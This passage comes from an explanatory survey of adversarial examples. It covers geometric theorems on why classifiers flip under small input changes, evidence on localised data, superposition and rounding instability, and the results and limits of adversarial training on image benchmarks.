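(The paper's theorem has exp(−2πε²), but the lemma behind it supports only this weaker term.)

A grey picture of 100 by 100 pixels is a point in a cube with 10,000 dimensions, one for each pixel's brightness. Moving a distance of 1 can turn one pixel from black to white, or shift every pixel by a hundredth of its range. Two random pictures in the cube are about 41 apart. If a class's pictures are spread evenly over the cube, at least 99.3% of them are either misclassified or within a distance of 1 of a picture that the model labels differently.

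But pictures spread evenly over the cube look like television static. A class that uses 99% of each pixel's range fills only about 2×10⁻⁴⁴ of the cube, and the formula then gives no guarantee for distances below about 5.6. For a class that uses half of each range, that distance is 47, which is more than the distance between two random pictures. Real pictures may well be localised data, meaning that their probability is concentrated in a region of exponentially small volume.

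If distance is the number of pixels changed, regardless of how much each changes, the guarantee for k pixels is 1 − 2U exp(−k²/n). For a class that fills the same cube evenly, changing 231 of the 10,000 pixels is enough to reach 99%. If distance is the largest change to any one pixel, the guarantee is much weaker. The formula is the same as for straight-line distance, so reaching 99% takes a change of nearly the full range from black to white. Shafahi and colleagues note that some regions come close to this limit, which fits the counterexample to Dohmatob's claim.

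All these results prove that a nearby flip exists, but they don't provide a way to find it. Shafahi and colleagues acknowledge that finding one could be too hard in practice.

### Data from a smooth generator

*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) replaces the sphere and the cube with a more plausible account of where images come from. It assumes that a generator turns d independent standard normal numbers into an image, as many image-generating networks do. It also assumes that the generator is smooth, which in the simplest version means that moving the random numbers by a distance of 1 moves the image by at most L.

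Any classifier that gives two verdicts equally often also splits the space of random numbers behind the images into two halves, because each set of random numbers gets the verdict of the image it produces. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that at least 95% of that space lies within a distance of 2 of the opposite half. Moving a distance of 2 in that space changes the generated image by at most 2L, so at least 95% of images lie within 2L of an image with the other verdict.

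The proof does not depend on which answers are right, so it applies to a perfect classifier too. Both images also come from the generator, which avoids the weakness in the chain of 200 edits, where the judgment might flip on unfinished text that nobody would submit.

The size of 2L relative to the images' length depends on d. If we scale the images to have the same average length as the lists of random numbers, that average lies between √(d − 1) and √d. With L = 1, a change of 2L is 2% of the length when d is 10,000, but 20% when d is 100. The guarantee gets stronger as the number of equally common labels grows, so it is weakest for a yes-or-no decision.

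An office that checks a fragile verdict with a similar model may not gain much, because the same change could flip both models' verdicts. Suppose two classifiers choose among three or more labels, they disagree on at most 1% of images, and neither assigns any single label to more than 49% of them. Fawzi and colleagues prove that for at least 81% of images, a single change of at most 2L changes both classifiers' labels.

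They also compared the theorem with trained networks, using generators with d = 100. For photographs of house numbers, the theorem guaranteed that a quarter of images had a flip within 36% of the typical image length. In practice, three networks had flips within about 3%, even when the search was limited to images the generator could produce. Some of that gap comes from a cautious estimate of L. When distance was measured in the generator's random input numbers, which doesn't involve L, the theorem's limit was about two and a half times the distance found for house numbers, and four to six times for small photographs of animals and vehicles. These networks therefore flipped at shorter distances than the geometry required, and something else must account for the difference.

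The theorem by Fawzi and colleagues also applies to people. If natural images came from a very smooth generator with very many dimensions, tiny changes to almost any image would alter what a person sees in it. Human vision appears more robust than that, and Fawzi and colleagues conclude that if it is, such a generator can't be a good description of natural images.

### What a perfect classifier would face

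The error-set results of Gilmer and colleagues and of Dohmatob do not apply to a model with no errors, and neither does the main theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues. Few models are exempt in practice, because when the features are normally distributed, an error rate of one in a million puts nearly every case within reach of an error. In an appendix, Mahloujifar and colleagues use the same concentration function to bound changes of verdict regardless of the right answer. The results of Shafahi and colleagues and of Fawzi and colleagues also apply to a perfect model, but what they imply depends on the task.

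For a benefit, they would mean that nearly every claimant is a small change away from a case that rightly gets the other verdict. Under the error-region definition, the model would not be making an error when it changed its verdict. But a small mistake in the record could then make almost any claimant lose their entitlement, so the office would need to check its records very carefully, however good its model was.

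If a change too faint to see never turns a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, a perfect classifier gives both versions the same label, and there must be a gap between cat photographs and dog photographs. The theorems then imply that real photographs don't fill the space in the way the proofs assume. This is a good reason to doubt that geometry alone explains why image classifiers are so easy to fool. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, similarly describes the sphere result as unlikely to explain practical adversarial examples by itself.

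### From pixels to words

The numbers don't carry over directly to language models, even though a long document has as many parts as a picture. A 5% change in a picture's length may be barely visible, but text has no equivalent, since a single changed word can decide a case.

The nearest match is the theorem about changed items. If it applied to 10,000-word files and a model that misjudges 1% of them, nearly every file would be within 304 word changes of one the model misjudges. But the theorem assumes that words are independent, and in real text each word depends heavily on its neighbours. In a benefits file, for example, "Allowance" is very likely to follow "Carer's". Text made of independent words would be gibberish, and the nearby misjudged file might be too. Even if it were readable, 304 new words are enough to describe a different claimant.

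Language models convert words into lists of numbers, called embeddings, so one could measure straight-line distances in that space instead. But most points there don't correspond to any word, so nobody can type them into a form. A theorem about those points may still matter to someone who can tamper with the model's internal numbers, but the benefits office can learn little from it about rewordings.

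The smooth-generator result has a similar problem. A language model also turns random numbers into text, but a tiny shift in one of them can replace "eligible" with "ineligible" and change the rest of the paragraph, so the generator isn't smooth under any distance based on the words themselves. A distance based on meaning might work better, but the theorem would apply only if the generator were smooth under that distance. Even for images, Fawzi and colleagues bound only the numerical size of a change and leave how visible it is to people as an open problem. Dohmatob likewise suspects that limits on numerical distance are the wrong way to describe what an attacker can do.

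## Whether real data meet the theorems' assumptions

Real photographs look nothing like television static, and the bounds for spheres and cubes weaken as the cases in a class cluster more tightly. If real cases cluster tightly enough, a robust classifier may be possible.

### What a robust rule needs

Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) prove in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class is localised. They assume that all cases lie in a ball of radius 1 in n dimensions, and that the classifier labels all but a share δ of them correctly, even after any change of length up to ε.

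The failure rate is an average over the classes, so at least one class has a failure rate of δ or less. Let A be the region in which the classifier gives this class's label. A member of the class is safe only if every point within ε of it lies in A. So at least a fraction 1 − δ of the class must lie in the core of A, which is what remains after removing a layer of thickness ε from its edge.

In high dimensions the core is a tiny fraction of A. Growing the core outwards by ε gives a shape that still fits inside A. By the Brunn–Minkowski inequality, growing a shape by ε raises the nth root of its volume by at least ε times the nth root of the unit ball's volume. Since A's volume is no larger than that ball's, the core has at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of A's volume. With n = 10,000 and ε = 0.01, this bound is about 2×10⁻⁴⁴.

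Part of this conclusion follows from Pal and colleagues' assumption that no change of length ε takes a case out of the ball. That assumption alone confines every case to a smaller ball with at most (1 − ε)ⁿ of the volume, so the theorem adds something only when A is much smaller than the whole ball. But the cube bound of Shafahi and colleagues leads to a similar conclusion without this assumption. If a label covers at most half the cube, the safe members of its class must fit into a fraction exp(−πε²)/(2πε) of the cube.

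Localisation alone does not guarantee that a robust classifier exists, because two classes could be concentrated in the same small region. Pal and colleagues therefore add a separation condition. Each class must have a region that contains all but a share δ of its members, and at most a share γ of its members may lie within 2ε of any other class's region. Under these conditions, there is a classifier that fails on at most a share δ + γ of cases when inputs change by up to ε.

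That classifier gives a class's label to every point that is within ε of that class's home and not within ε of any other home. A case that lies in its own home and more than 2ε from every other home keeps its label after a change of up to ε, because it is still within ε of its own home and more than ε from the others.

This proof relies on the gaps between classes, not on the volume of the regions they occupy. Small volume still matters because classes that filled a high-dimensional space would leave no room for gaps. The proof doesn't show how to learn the classifier from examples, since whoever builds it must already know where those regions are.

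Carer's Allowance has no such gap. Claimants earning £203.99 and £204.01 are 2p apart and need different verdicts, however localised the applications are in other respects. If many people earn close to the limit, γ is large and the theorem's guarantee is weak.

### Two classes on a sphere

Pal and colleagues give an example in which the earlier bound guarantees nothing. The data lie on a sphere of radius 1, say in 10,001 dimensions, and each of two classes supplies half of all cases. The distance from a fixed point P on the sphere to a member of class 1, measured along the surface, is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.1. Class 2 covers the rest of the sphere evenly.

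If all distances from P are equally likely, the density of class 1 grows without limit approaching P. The density limit V in the sphere bound is then infinite, so the bound gives no information.

A simple linear rule is fairly robust here. It makes one flat cut through the sphere and gives label 1 to everything within 0.1 of P. A change of length ε, up to 0.1, can flip a share ε/0.1 of class 1 and almost none of class 2. A change of 0.01 flips a tenth of class 1, or 5% of all cases, and a change of 0.05 flips a quarter of all cases. If each class filled a hemisphere, a change of 0.05 could flip all but 0.6 in a million cases.

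A different cut, which gives label 1 to everything within 0.8 of P, does far better. All of class 1 and nearly all of class 2 then have a margin of at least 0.7. Class 2 has this margin because nearly all of a high-dimensional sphere lies close to the equator, which is about 1.57 from P with P as the north pole. All but about 3 in ten million members of class 2 are more than 1.52 from P. The odd density of class 1 isn't essential either, because this cut works just as well if class 1 covers its small cap evenly.

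Both rules label nearly every case correctly. They differ in where they put the boundary within a large region that contains almost no cases, so they would score nearly the same on a test of ordinary cases.

### Adding pixels

Shafahi and colleagues examine whether high dimension itself makes images harder to classify robustly. They use MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits of 28 by 28 pixels, and enlarge each digit by replacing every pixel with a block of b by b identical pixels. With b = 2, the number of dimensions rises from 784 to 3,136.

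Suppose that, for every possible classifier of the original digits, at least a share p of some class has an adversarial example within distance ε. Their theorem shows that the same is then true of the enlarged digits within distance bε, and that the converse also holds. Enlarging makes the picture b times as long too, so the limit stays the same relative to the picture's length.

This holds because any classifier of enlarged digits can also classify original digits by enlarging them first. By assumption, changes of length ε to the original digits fool this two-step classifier on a share p of them. Enlarging turns those changes into changes of length bε, which fool the classifier of enlarged digits. Conversely, any classifier of original digits can classify enlarged ones by first averaging each block. Averaging shrinks a change of length bε to ε or less.

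In the paper's experiments, ordinary training produced classifiers that were much easier to fool on enlarged digits. The theorem shows that enlarging the digits does not lower the limit on robustness, so the training must be the cause. Adversarial training, which trains a network on pictures altered to fool it, removed most of this weakness. The size of the changes that these classifiers withstood roughly doubled from 28 to 56 pixels, and again from 56 to 112.

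Shafahi and colleagues also compared the 56-pixel digits with CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The two tasks have almost the same number of dimensions, 3,136 and 3,072, but the photographs were far easier to attack, with or without adversarial training. They attribute this to the photographs' complexity. Neighbouring pixels match more often in the digits, so the digits are more localised. This explanation is plausible, but the photographs are also harder to classify even without an attack, and one comparison can't separate the two explanations.

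The theorem covers only copied pixels, which add no information. A better camera records new detail, which could help a classifier or introduce new sources of error.

Shafahi and colleagues conclude that whether adversarial examples are inevitable is an "ill-posed" question. Every classification problem has some limit on robustness, but the limit depends on the data, the strength of the attack and how we measure a change. They doubt that anyone can know the exact limit for real photographs, and suspect that it may be much worse than we'd expect for complex ones.

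### Estimating the limit from data

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tried to estimate how vulnerable a classifier of real pictures must be because of concentration of measure. Suppose a classifier must get 5% of pictures wrong, but we may choose which 5%. We choose them so that as few other pictures as possible are within a small change of an error. The share of pictures that are either errors or within that small change of one is the lowest failure rate under attack that concentration allows.

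Nobody can search every possible set of errors, so they covered the dense clusters of pictures with boxes, treated everything outside the boxes as errors, and checked the result on fresh pictures. With enough boxes and pictures, the best arrangement of boxes gives the true limit, but their search may not find that arrangement.

On CIFAR-10, they let each colour value change by up to 8 steps on its 0 to 255 scale. They found an error set that contained 5.9% of pictures, with 18.1% within reach of it. A 2018 network, among the best robust networks of its time, got 12.7% of pictures wrong ordinarily and 53% wrong under attack. A set closer to that network's ordinary error rate contained 14.2% of pictures, with 29.2% within reach. On MNIST, the same kind of network seemed close to the limit, since it got 10.7% wrong under attack and the estimated minimum was 8.3%.

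That last result didn't hold up when Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, replaced the boxes with half-spaces, the shapes that grow least when features are normally distributed. A picture then counts as an error if some weighted sum of its pixel values passes a cutoff. They first tried this on 784 independent normal features, where the true answer is known. If half of all cases are errors and each feature may move by 1, the smallest possible share of cases within reach of an error is 84.13%. The half-space search found 84.18%, while the box method couldn't get below 100%.

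The half-space search also found much lower limits for real pictures. For MNIST, with the same changes as before, a 1.25% error rate put only 1.75% of digits within reach of an error, so the network that had seemed close to the limit was far from it. For CIFAR-10, a 5.2% error rate put 6.3% of pictures within reach, so concentration would allow a classifier to be both correct and robust on more than 93% of them.

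Photographs differ a great deal in some respects, such as overall brightness, which helps explain why so few are close to an error despite the theorems. If a classifier went wrong on only the brightest 5% of photographs, a change of 8 steps in 255 would bring few others into that group.

Concentration of measure therefore can't be the main reason these networks are fragile, but this doesn't show that someone could train a classifier that reaches the limit. The hypothetical classifier is right about every picture outside the chosen set, and its errors fall where they do least harm. A real classifier's errors may instead cluster on pictures whose labels people dispute. The estimates also use the error-region definition, so they don't count a changed verdict if the new one is correct. The networks in the comparison date from 2018 and 2019, so the gap may have narrowed since.

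### Larger pictures in practice

These benchmarks use very small pictures. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested what happens as real pictures get larger. They shrank large originals so that the same scenes appeared at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They used three collections. VegSeed shows 15 kinds of vegetable seed, another shows 30 kinds of food, and the third contains AI-generated pictures, where the task is to identify which of ten image generators made each one. For each collection and size, they trained four kinds of network, once without a defence and once with each of three defences, which gave 192 networks in total.

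To measure localisation, they drew a box around all the pictures of a class, with its sides along the directions in which those pictures vary. If the box has volume v in n dimensions, the localisation value is λ = −ln(v)/n, and the typical side of the box is e^(−λ), on a scale where the full range of a pixel value is 1. For VegSeed, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 pixels a side to 2.91 at 96, so the typical side shrank from 0.45 to about 0.05. The average λ rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for the food pictures and from 1.28 to 2.70 for the AI-generated ones.

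These values make the cube bound too weak to be useful. A class that fits into such a box must, somewhere, be at least e^(λn) times as dense as an even spread over the cube. The bound gives no guarantee unless the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds about λ/π. For VegSeed at 32 pixels, that is 0.25, equivalent to changing every value by half its range. Even two random pictures of static differ by only about 0.17. In the study, attackers who would accept any wrong label fooled even the most robust networks on 90% of pictures with a mean squared change of less than 0.001.

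The box is a crude measure and can be wrong in either direction. A class may fill very little of its box, and so be more localised than λ indicates. The box may also be too small because the sample has too few pictures. At 96 pixels a side, a picture has 27,648 values, and the method needs at least that many pictures per class. VegSeed has only 300 per class, so Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues made about 100 altered copies of each picture by flipping, rotating, cropping, filtering and compressing it. They describe the copies as a numerical device, not a faithful sample of the class.

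When a sample has barely more pictures than dimensions, it looks flat in some directions by chance. For independent pictures of static, this effect alone would raise λ by almost 0.4 between 32 and 96 pixels. Near-copies probably make it worse, so part of the measured rise may not be real. The conclusion about the bound looks safer, because even if the true λ for VegSeed were 0.08 instead of 0.80, the bound would still require a mean squared change nearly 40 times the one that fooled the toughest VegSeed network.

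A large λ doesn't mean the classes are well separated, either. At 96 pixels, λ is 2.31 for the whole VegSeed collection, so most of the localisation comes from features that all the seed pictures share. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider it generally intractable to check whether real classes meet the separation condition.

Larger pictures were easier to attack, despite the stronger localisation. For each size, the table shows the change needed to make the most robust network misclassify 90% of the pictures it had classified correctly. The per-value figures are root-mean-square changes, as a percentage of the full range.

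| Collection | Change per value, 64 pixels | Change per value, 400 pixels | Total length, 64 pixels | Total length, 400 pixels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vegetable seeds | 2.6% | 0.7% | 2.9 | 4.6 |
| Food | 1.8% | 0.8% | 2.0 | 5.2 |
| AI-generated | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.9 | 1.2 |

"Easier" here means that each value needs to change less. The total length of the change still grew, because a picture 400 pixels on a side has 39 times as many values as one 64 pixels on a side. But it grew by less than 6.25 times, the increase in side length, whereas the limit for enlarged digits grows in proportion to side length.

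Attackers who wanted a specific wrong label had to make a larger change than those who would accept any wrong label. For seeds, the change was on average about twice as large at 64 pixels, but only 1.5 times as large at 400.

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether geometry, the data or the networks cause the decline. I think geometry alone cannot cause it, because the averaging step in the enlarged-digits proof works for any picture.

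Shrinking a 256-pixel picture to 64 pixels by averaging blocks never increases the mean squared size of a change made to the picture. A classifier that shrinks its pictures and passes them to the 64-pixel network is therefore about as hard to fool, per value, as that network. It loses any accuracy the extra detail would have added, and the networks for smaller pictures were typically less accurate. Shafahi and colleagues also suggest reducing the number of dimensions as a possible defence, if the classifier stays accurate.

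*On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (Khoury and Hadfield-Menell, 2018) suggests how localised data can leave a model so vulnerable to small changes in its input. Suppose the cases lie on a thin sheet in a space with many more dimensions. A model can label every point on the sheet correctly even if its decision boundary runs very close to the sheet. To be robust, it must also label every point within a given distance of the sheet correctly, but ordinary training data include no examples off the sheet. The more dimensions the space has beyond those of the sheet, the more directions lead off it.

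On a benefits form, for example, weekly pay might always equal hours worked times the hourly rate. A model could add any multiple of the difference between these two amounts to its score without changing its verdict on any form where they match. If the multiple were large enough, a rounding error of a penny could flip the verdict.

Adversarial training adds altered copies of each training case to try to fill in the missing region. Khoury and Hadfield-Menell prove that, in their setting, copies drawn from small balls around the training cases are not enough to learn a robust boundary with realistic amounts of data. A rule that gives each new case the label of the nearest training case does not have this problem.

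### Human vision as evidence

Pal and colleagues treat people as robust, though imperfect, classifiers of photographs. If that is right, their theorem suggests that natural photographs are localised. But small changes to a photograph can sometimes mislead people too.

In *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans*, Elsayed, Shankar and colleagues (2018) used models adapted to match the first stages of human vision to make changes to pictures that fool many vision models at once. The changes influenced how people classified the pictures when they had limited time. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) also found that subtle changes affect people.

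Other experiments suggest that people and networks have less in common. *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* reports that people's agreement with networks on adversarial images was weak and varied widely. Much of the agreement seemed to come from people using features such as colour to make educated guesses among a few possible answers. When the experimenters controlled for such factors, agreement fell to near chance. *Humans can decipher adversarial images* reports that people can reliably anticipate the labels machines will give, even for pictures that look like static, though people can predict a machine's mistake without making it themselves.

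Influencing people's hurried answers is also a much weaker effect than reversing what they see when they look carefully, so these experiments don't refute the claim that human vision is robust to small changes.

The claim is still hard to test, because nobody can calculate which change to each pixel would most disrupt a brain's judgment, as an attacker can for a network. Experimenters have to use changes that work on networks, which may not work on people. Small changes that no one has found might flip people's judgments of many photographs. The claim is also partly circular, because the right label for a photograph usually means what people see in it.

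Robustness certificates are stronger evidence because they are proofs. Leino and colleagues obtained them for many handwritten digits, and Pal and colleagues also point to certified defences with useful guarantees for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs.

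## Instability that comes from training and computation, and how far it can be removed

Image classifiers flip under much smaller changes to an image than the geometry of real photographs seems to require, so some of their fragility must come from how people train and run them. Researchers have proposed several causes, and more than one probably contributes.

### Patterns that predict well and break easily

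Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that classifiers are fragile because they learn patterns that really do help predict the label. Training rewards any such pattern, whether or not a person would notice it. Suppose claimants who get help from an advice centre usually qualify, and the centre's staff write "hrs" where other people write "hours". A model that relies on the abbreviation makes fewer mistakes, but changing "hrs" to "hours" can then move its score.

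Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number. A feature is useful if the average of y·f(x) is above zero, where y is the correct label, written as +1 or −1. It is robustly useful if that average stays above zero after an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every input. A fragile feature is useful but not robustly useful.

To test whether real photographs contain such features, they picked a random new label for each picture from CIFAR-10, then altered the picture very slightly so that an ordinary network gave it that label. A picture now labelled "cat" might still look like a dog. They trained a new network only on these apparently mislabelled pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with the correct labels. It got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing.

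In a harsher version, every dog got the same wrong label, every cat got another, and so on, so the features people could see in the pictures predicted the wrong answer. The new network still got 43.7% right, so the tiny alterations must have carried information about the classes.

They also used a robust network to rebuild the training pictures with mainly the features that network relied on. Ordinary training on the rebuilt pictures produced a fairly robust classifier. This is weaker evidence, because using a robust network to make the pictures could have transferred some of its robustness to the classifier.

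Fragile features would explain why one alteration often fools several models, since networks trained on similar data tend to pick up similar features. But they don't account for every flip. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) describes "adversarial bugs", which exploit a blind spot in one set of weights without adding or removing any useful feature. The office could deal with "hrs" by standardising the wording of its training files, but a blind spot would probably turn up somewhere else after retraining.

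### Many features in few neurons

Another possible cause is superposition, in which a layer of a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each layer produces a list of numbers, one per neuron, and a feature corresponds roughly to a direction in the space of those lists. A layer with 20 neurons has room for only 20 directions at right angles to each other, but it can represent many more features if their directions overlap. If most features are absent from most inputs, few are active at once, so they rarely interfere much.

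An attacker can make the interference between features add up. Suppose one feature overlaps by 0.2 with each of 99 others. Shifting each of the others by 0.05 in the right direction moves the first by 99 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.99. Without overlap, shifting every feature by 0.05 would move the first by only 0.05.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) trained 30 small networks, each with 100 features and 20 neurons. They varied how often each feature appeared in the data, which controls how much the features overlap (superposition). Networks with more superposition were generally easier to attack, apart from a dip in vulnerability where features paired off in opposite directions. Adversarial training reduced superposition.

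The evidence from ResNet18, a realistic image classifier, is less direct because nobody knows how to set or measure its superposition. Gorton and Lewis used a second network to rebuild a layer's activity from a few features at a time. It made smaller errors on robust versions of ResNet18, which they take as a sign of less overlap between features. A strong attack also raised the number of active features in the last stage from about 126 to 351.

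Both findings fit the hypothesis, but a robust network's activity may be easier to rebuild because the network responds less to fine detail. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they can't tell how much of a real network's fragility comes from superposition. If most of it does, a network of a given size would have to represent fewer features to be robust.

### Fragile from the start, and costly to smooth

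Some networks are fragile even before training. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (Daniely, 2025) studies networks with random weights, the usual starting point for training. In the simplest case, every neuron in the first layer receives all d numbers of the input, and the network treats positive and negative signals symmetrically. For any fixed input, the output is zero or changes sign within a distance of τ/√(d − 2) times the input's length, with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−τ²/32). For at least 99% of random networks, this distance is within 13% of the input's length when d = 10,000 and within 1.3% when d = 1,000,000.

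The proof uses the fact that a random network has no preferred direction, so giving it a fixed input is like giving a randomly rotated input to a fixed network. By symmetry, the output is positive for half of the rotated inputs and negative for the other half. Concentration of measure then implies that nearly all of them lie close to inputs with the opposite sign. Because the randomness is in the network rather than the data, this holds even when the data are localised.

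Daniely's main advance is to extend this to convolutional networks, which apply the same pattern detectors at every position in a picture. But d then counts only the numbers at each position, and a raw colour photograph has three per pixel, far too few for the bound to be informative. Training also changes the weights, so the theorem doesn't show that the fragility remains after training.

Training can remove fragility only if the network can fit the data with a smooth function. In *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, Bubeck and Sellke (2021) prove that, under certain conditions, a smooth fit takes d times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as fitting the data at all, where d is the dimension of the data.

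Let L be the steepest rate at which the model's score changes with its input. The smaller L is, the wider the margin that a given score guarantees. Suppose a model with p parameters is trained on n examples with d-dimensional inputs and somewhat noisy labels. If the model fits the examples so closely that it reproduces some of the noise, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) gives a lower bound on L of about √(nd/p).

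The argument is roughly that a smooth function barely varies across high-dimensional cases, again because of concentration of measure. A single function chosen in advance therefore has only about an exp(−nd/L²) chance of matching the noise in n labels. A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) substantially different functions. For one of them to match, p must be at least about nd/L², and rearranging this gives the bound.

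CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures of 3,072 numbers each. About 50,000 parameters might be enough to fit them, but fitting them smoothly would take about 154 million, ignoring constant factors. The larger estimate assumes that the pictures satisfy an isoperimetric inequality, which localised data may not. For arbitrary data, *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* proves only that the model's Lipschitz constant is at least about √(n/p), where n is the number of training examples and p the number of parameters. This bound does not rule out a smooth fit with 50,000 parameters. *Does Order Matter* (2026) mentions further extensions, including one to the losses that classifiers commonly use.

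The law sets only a minimum steepness, so a huge network can still be steep. It also doesn't apply to a model that hasn't fitted the noise in its training data. If the office stopped training before its model had memorised the clerks' past mistakes, the law wouldn't limit how smooth the model could be.

### Rounding when two answers nearly tie

Rounding errors can also flip a language model's judgments. A computer rounds after each operation, so the order in which it adds numbers can affect the result. In a common number format, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Graphics chips split long sums among many processors, and the order can depend on the hardware or on how many other requests the server is handling. The same application can therefore get slightly different scores even at temperature zero.

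Islam, Villarreal and colleagues (2026), in *Numerical Instability and Chaos*, followed tiny differences of this kind through two language models, with 8 billion and 20 billion parameters. They made minute changes to the numbers that represent a prompt inside the model. Most had no effect because rounding wiped them out, but a few made the output jump far more than their size would suggest. The output depended on the direction of the change, as expected from a smooth function, only when the changes were larger.

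A jump like this affects a verdict only if two answers nearly tie. Islam and colleagues adjusted the numbers representing the prompt "The capital of France is" until the top two candidates for the next word had almost equal scores. They tested a grid of points around this near-tie, spaced one ten-billionth apart. About 16% of neighbouring points had different top answers, and the two answers formed hundreds of scattered patches with no clean line between them. More precise arithmetic moved these effects to smaller scales but did not remove them.

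The tie was artificial, so this result doesn't show how often answers to ordinary prompts would flip. On two sets of ordinary test prompts, the average gap between the top two scores was between about 0.5 and 1. In three of the four combinations of model and prompt set, the tiny changes left that gap the same to four decimal places. Islam and colleagues also suggest that rounding explains many failures in systems where several models work together, but they didn't test this.

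Rounding has more chances to affect a verdict when a model writes a long analysis first, because one different word changes the text the model reads from then on. If rounding decided one word in 10,000, a 5,000-word analysis would have a 39% chance of containing at least one word decided by rounding. Many of the changed analyses would still lead to the same verdict.

### Training on the worst case

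The main remedy for fragile image classifiers is adversarial training. *Auto-ART* (2026) credits Madry and colleagues with its standard form, which looks for the weights that minimise the average loss after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each training case. On CIFAR-10, the usual limit lets each colour value move by 8 steps in 255. A typical version works through the pictures in small batches:

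1. Add a small random change to each picture, within the limit.
2. Work out how the loss responds to each colour value, and move every value slightly in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Pull back any value that has moved more than 8 steps from the original, then repeat from the second step, often ten times in all.
4. Adjust the network's weights to lower the loss on the altered pictures, and take the next batch.

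With ten repeats, each adjustment takes about eleven times as much computation as in ordinary training. A popular variant, TRADES, minimizes the loss on the original picture plus β times a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the original and altered versions.

The search in the second and third steps can miss the worst change, so a weak attack can make a network look more robust than it is. Researchers now usually test with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. According to *Auto-ART*, when AutoAttack's designers retested more than 50 defended models, they found that the original results often overstated robustness by more than ten percentage points.

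RobustBench, a public leaderboard, collects results from this test. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the most robust model for each benchmark. CIFAR-100 is like CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes.

| Benchmark | Allowed change per colour value | Correct on ordinary pictures | Correct under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 steps in 255 | 93.6% | 75.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 steps in 255 | 75.1% | 44.8% |
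| ImageNet | 4 steps in 255 | 78.8% | 62.1% |

On CIFAR-10, the best model classifies about 18% of the pictures correctly in their original form but incorrectly after a small change. The figure is 17% for ImageNet and 30% for CIFAR-100.

These models all date from 2024, and later ones have done about as well. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) reached 75.0% under attack on CIFAR-10, with a higher ordinary accuracy of 95.8%. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) reached 76.6% without adversarial training, using a network built from coupled oscillators. That network starts each run from a random state, so they had to use a different version of AutoAttack, and the score isn't directly comparable with the others. Its robustness also fell sharply when they changed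 the oscillators' dimension from two to four. The leaderboard also leaves out some larger systems, such as those in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), which were adversarially trained on images and captions from across the web.

Much of the recent progress has come from extra training pictures. A smaller network that Wu, Song and colleagues trained only on real CIFAR-10 pictures got 57% right under a somewhat weaker attack. It got 74% when nine-tenths of the training pictures came from a pool of 50 million synthetic ones. Returns seem to diminish. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) reports 73.7% accuracy after training on 500 million samples. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that gains level off near 90%, partly because some of the altered pictures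 also fool people. A changed verdict on those pictures may not be a mistake.

More training doesn't always help either. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) describes runs in which accuracy on new pictures under attack peaked partway through training and then fell.

Adversarial training also doesn't necessarily put the boundary where people would. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images on which two robust ImageNet classifiers disagreed, for instance over whether a picture showed a lion or a golden retriever. They asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each of the four classifiers in the study matched individual people's choices about half the time.

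The average had to be one half, because on every image exactly one of the two classifiers matched a given person. But a classifier with humanlike boundaries would have scored well above the other three, and none did. A better measure comes from 17 other robust classifiers that were not used to make the images. They agreed with people 67% of the time on average, while people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

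### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Robust networks usually make more mistakes on ordinary pictures than standard networks do. Bunzel compared 184 robust networks with standard ones of the same or a similar design and found that the robust ones were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate, depending on the benchmark. Researchers disagree about whether this loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

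*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) argues that making a model more robust can make it less accurate. In its example, with numbers chosen for illustration, each case has one strong feature, +1 or −1, that points to the right answer 95% of the time. Each case also has 10,000 weak features, drawn from normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and a mean shifted 0.03 from zero towards the right answer. One weak feature is almost useless on its own, but the average of all 10,000 points to the right answer 99.9% of the time.

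If an attacker moves every feature by 0.06, the weak features' means go from 0.03 on the correct side to 0.03 on the wrong side, and their average gives the wrong answer 99.9% of the time. The strong feature hardly changes, so a rule that uses only that feature is still right 95% of the time.

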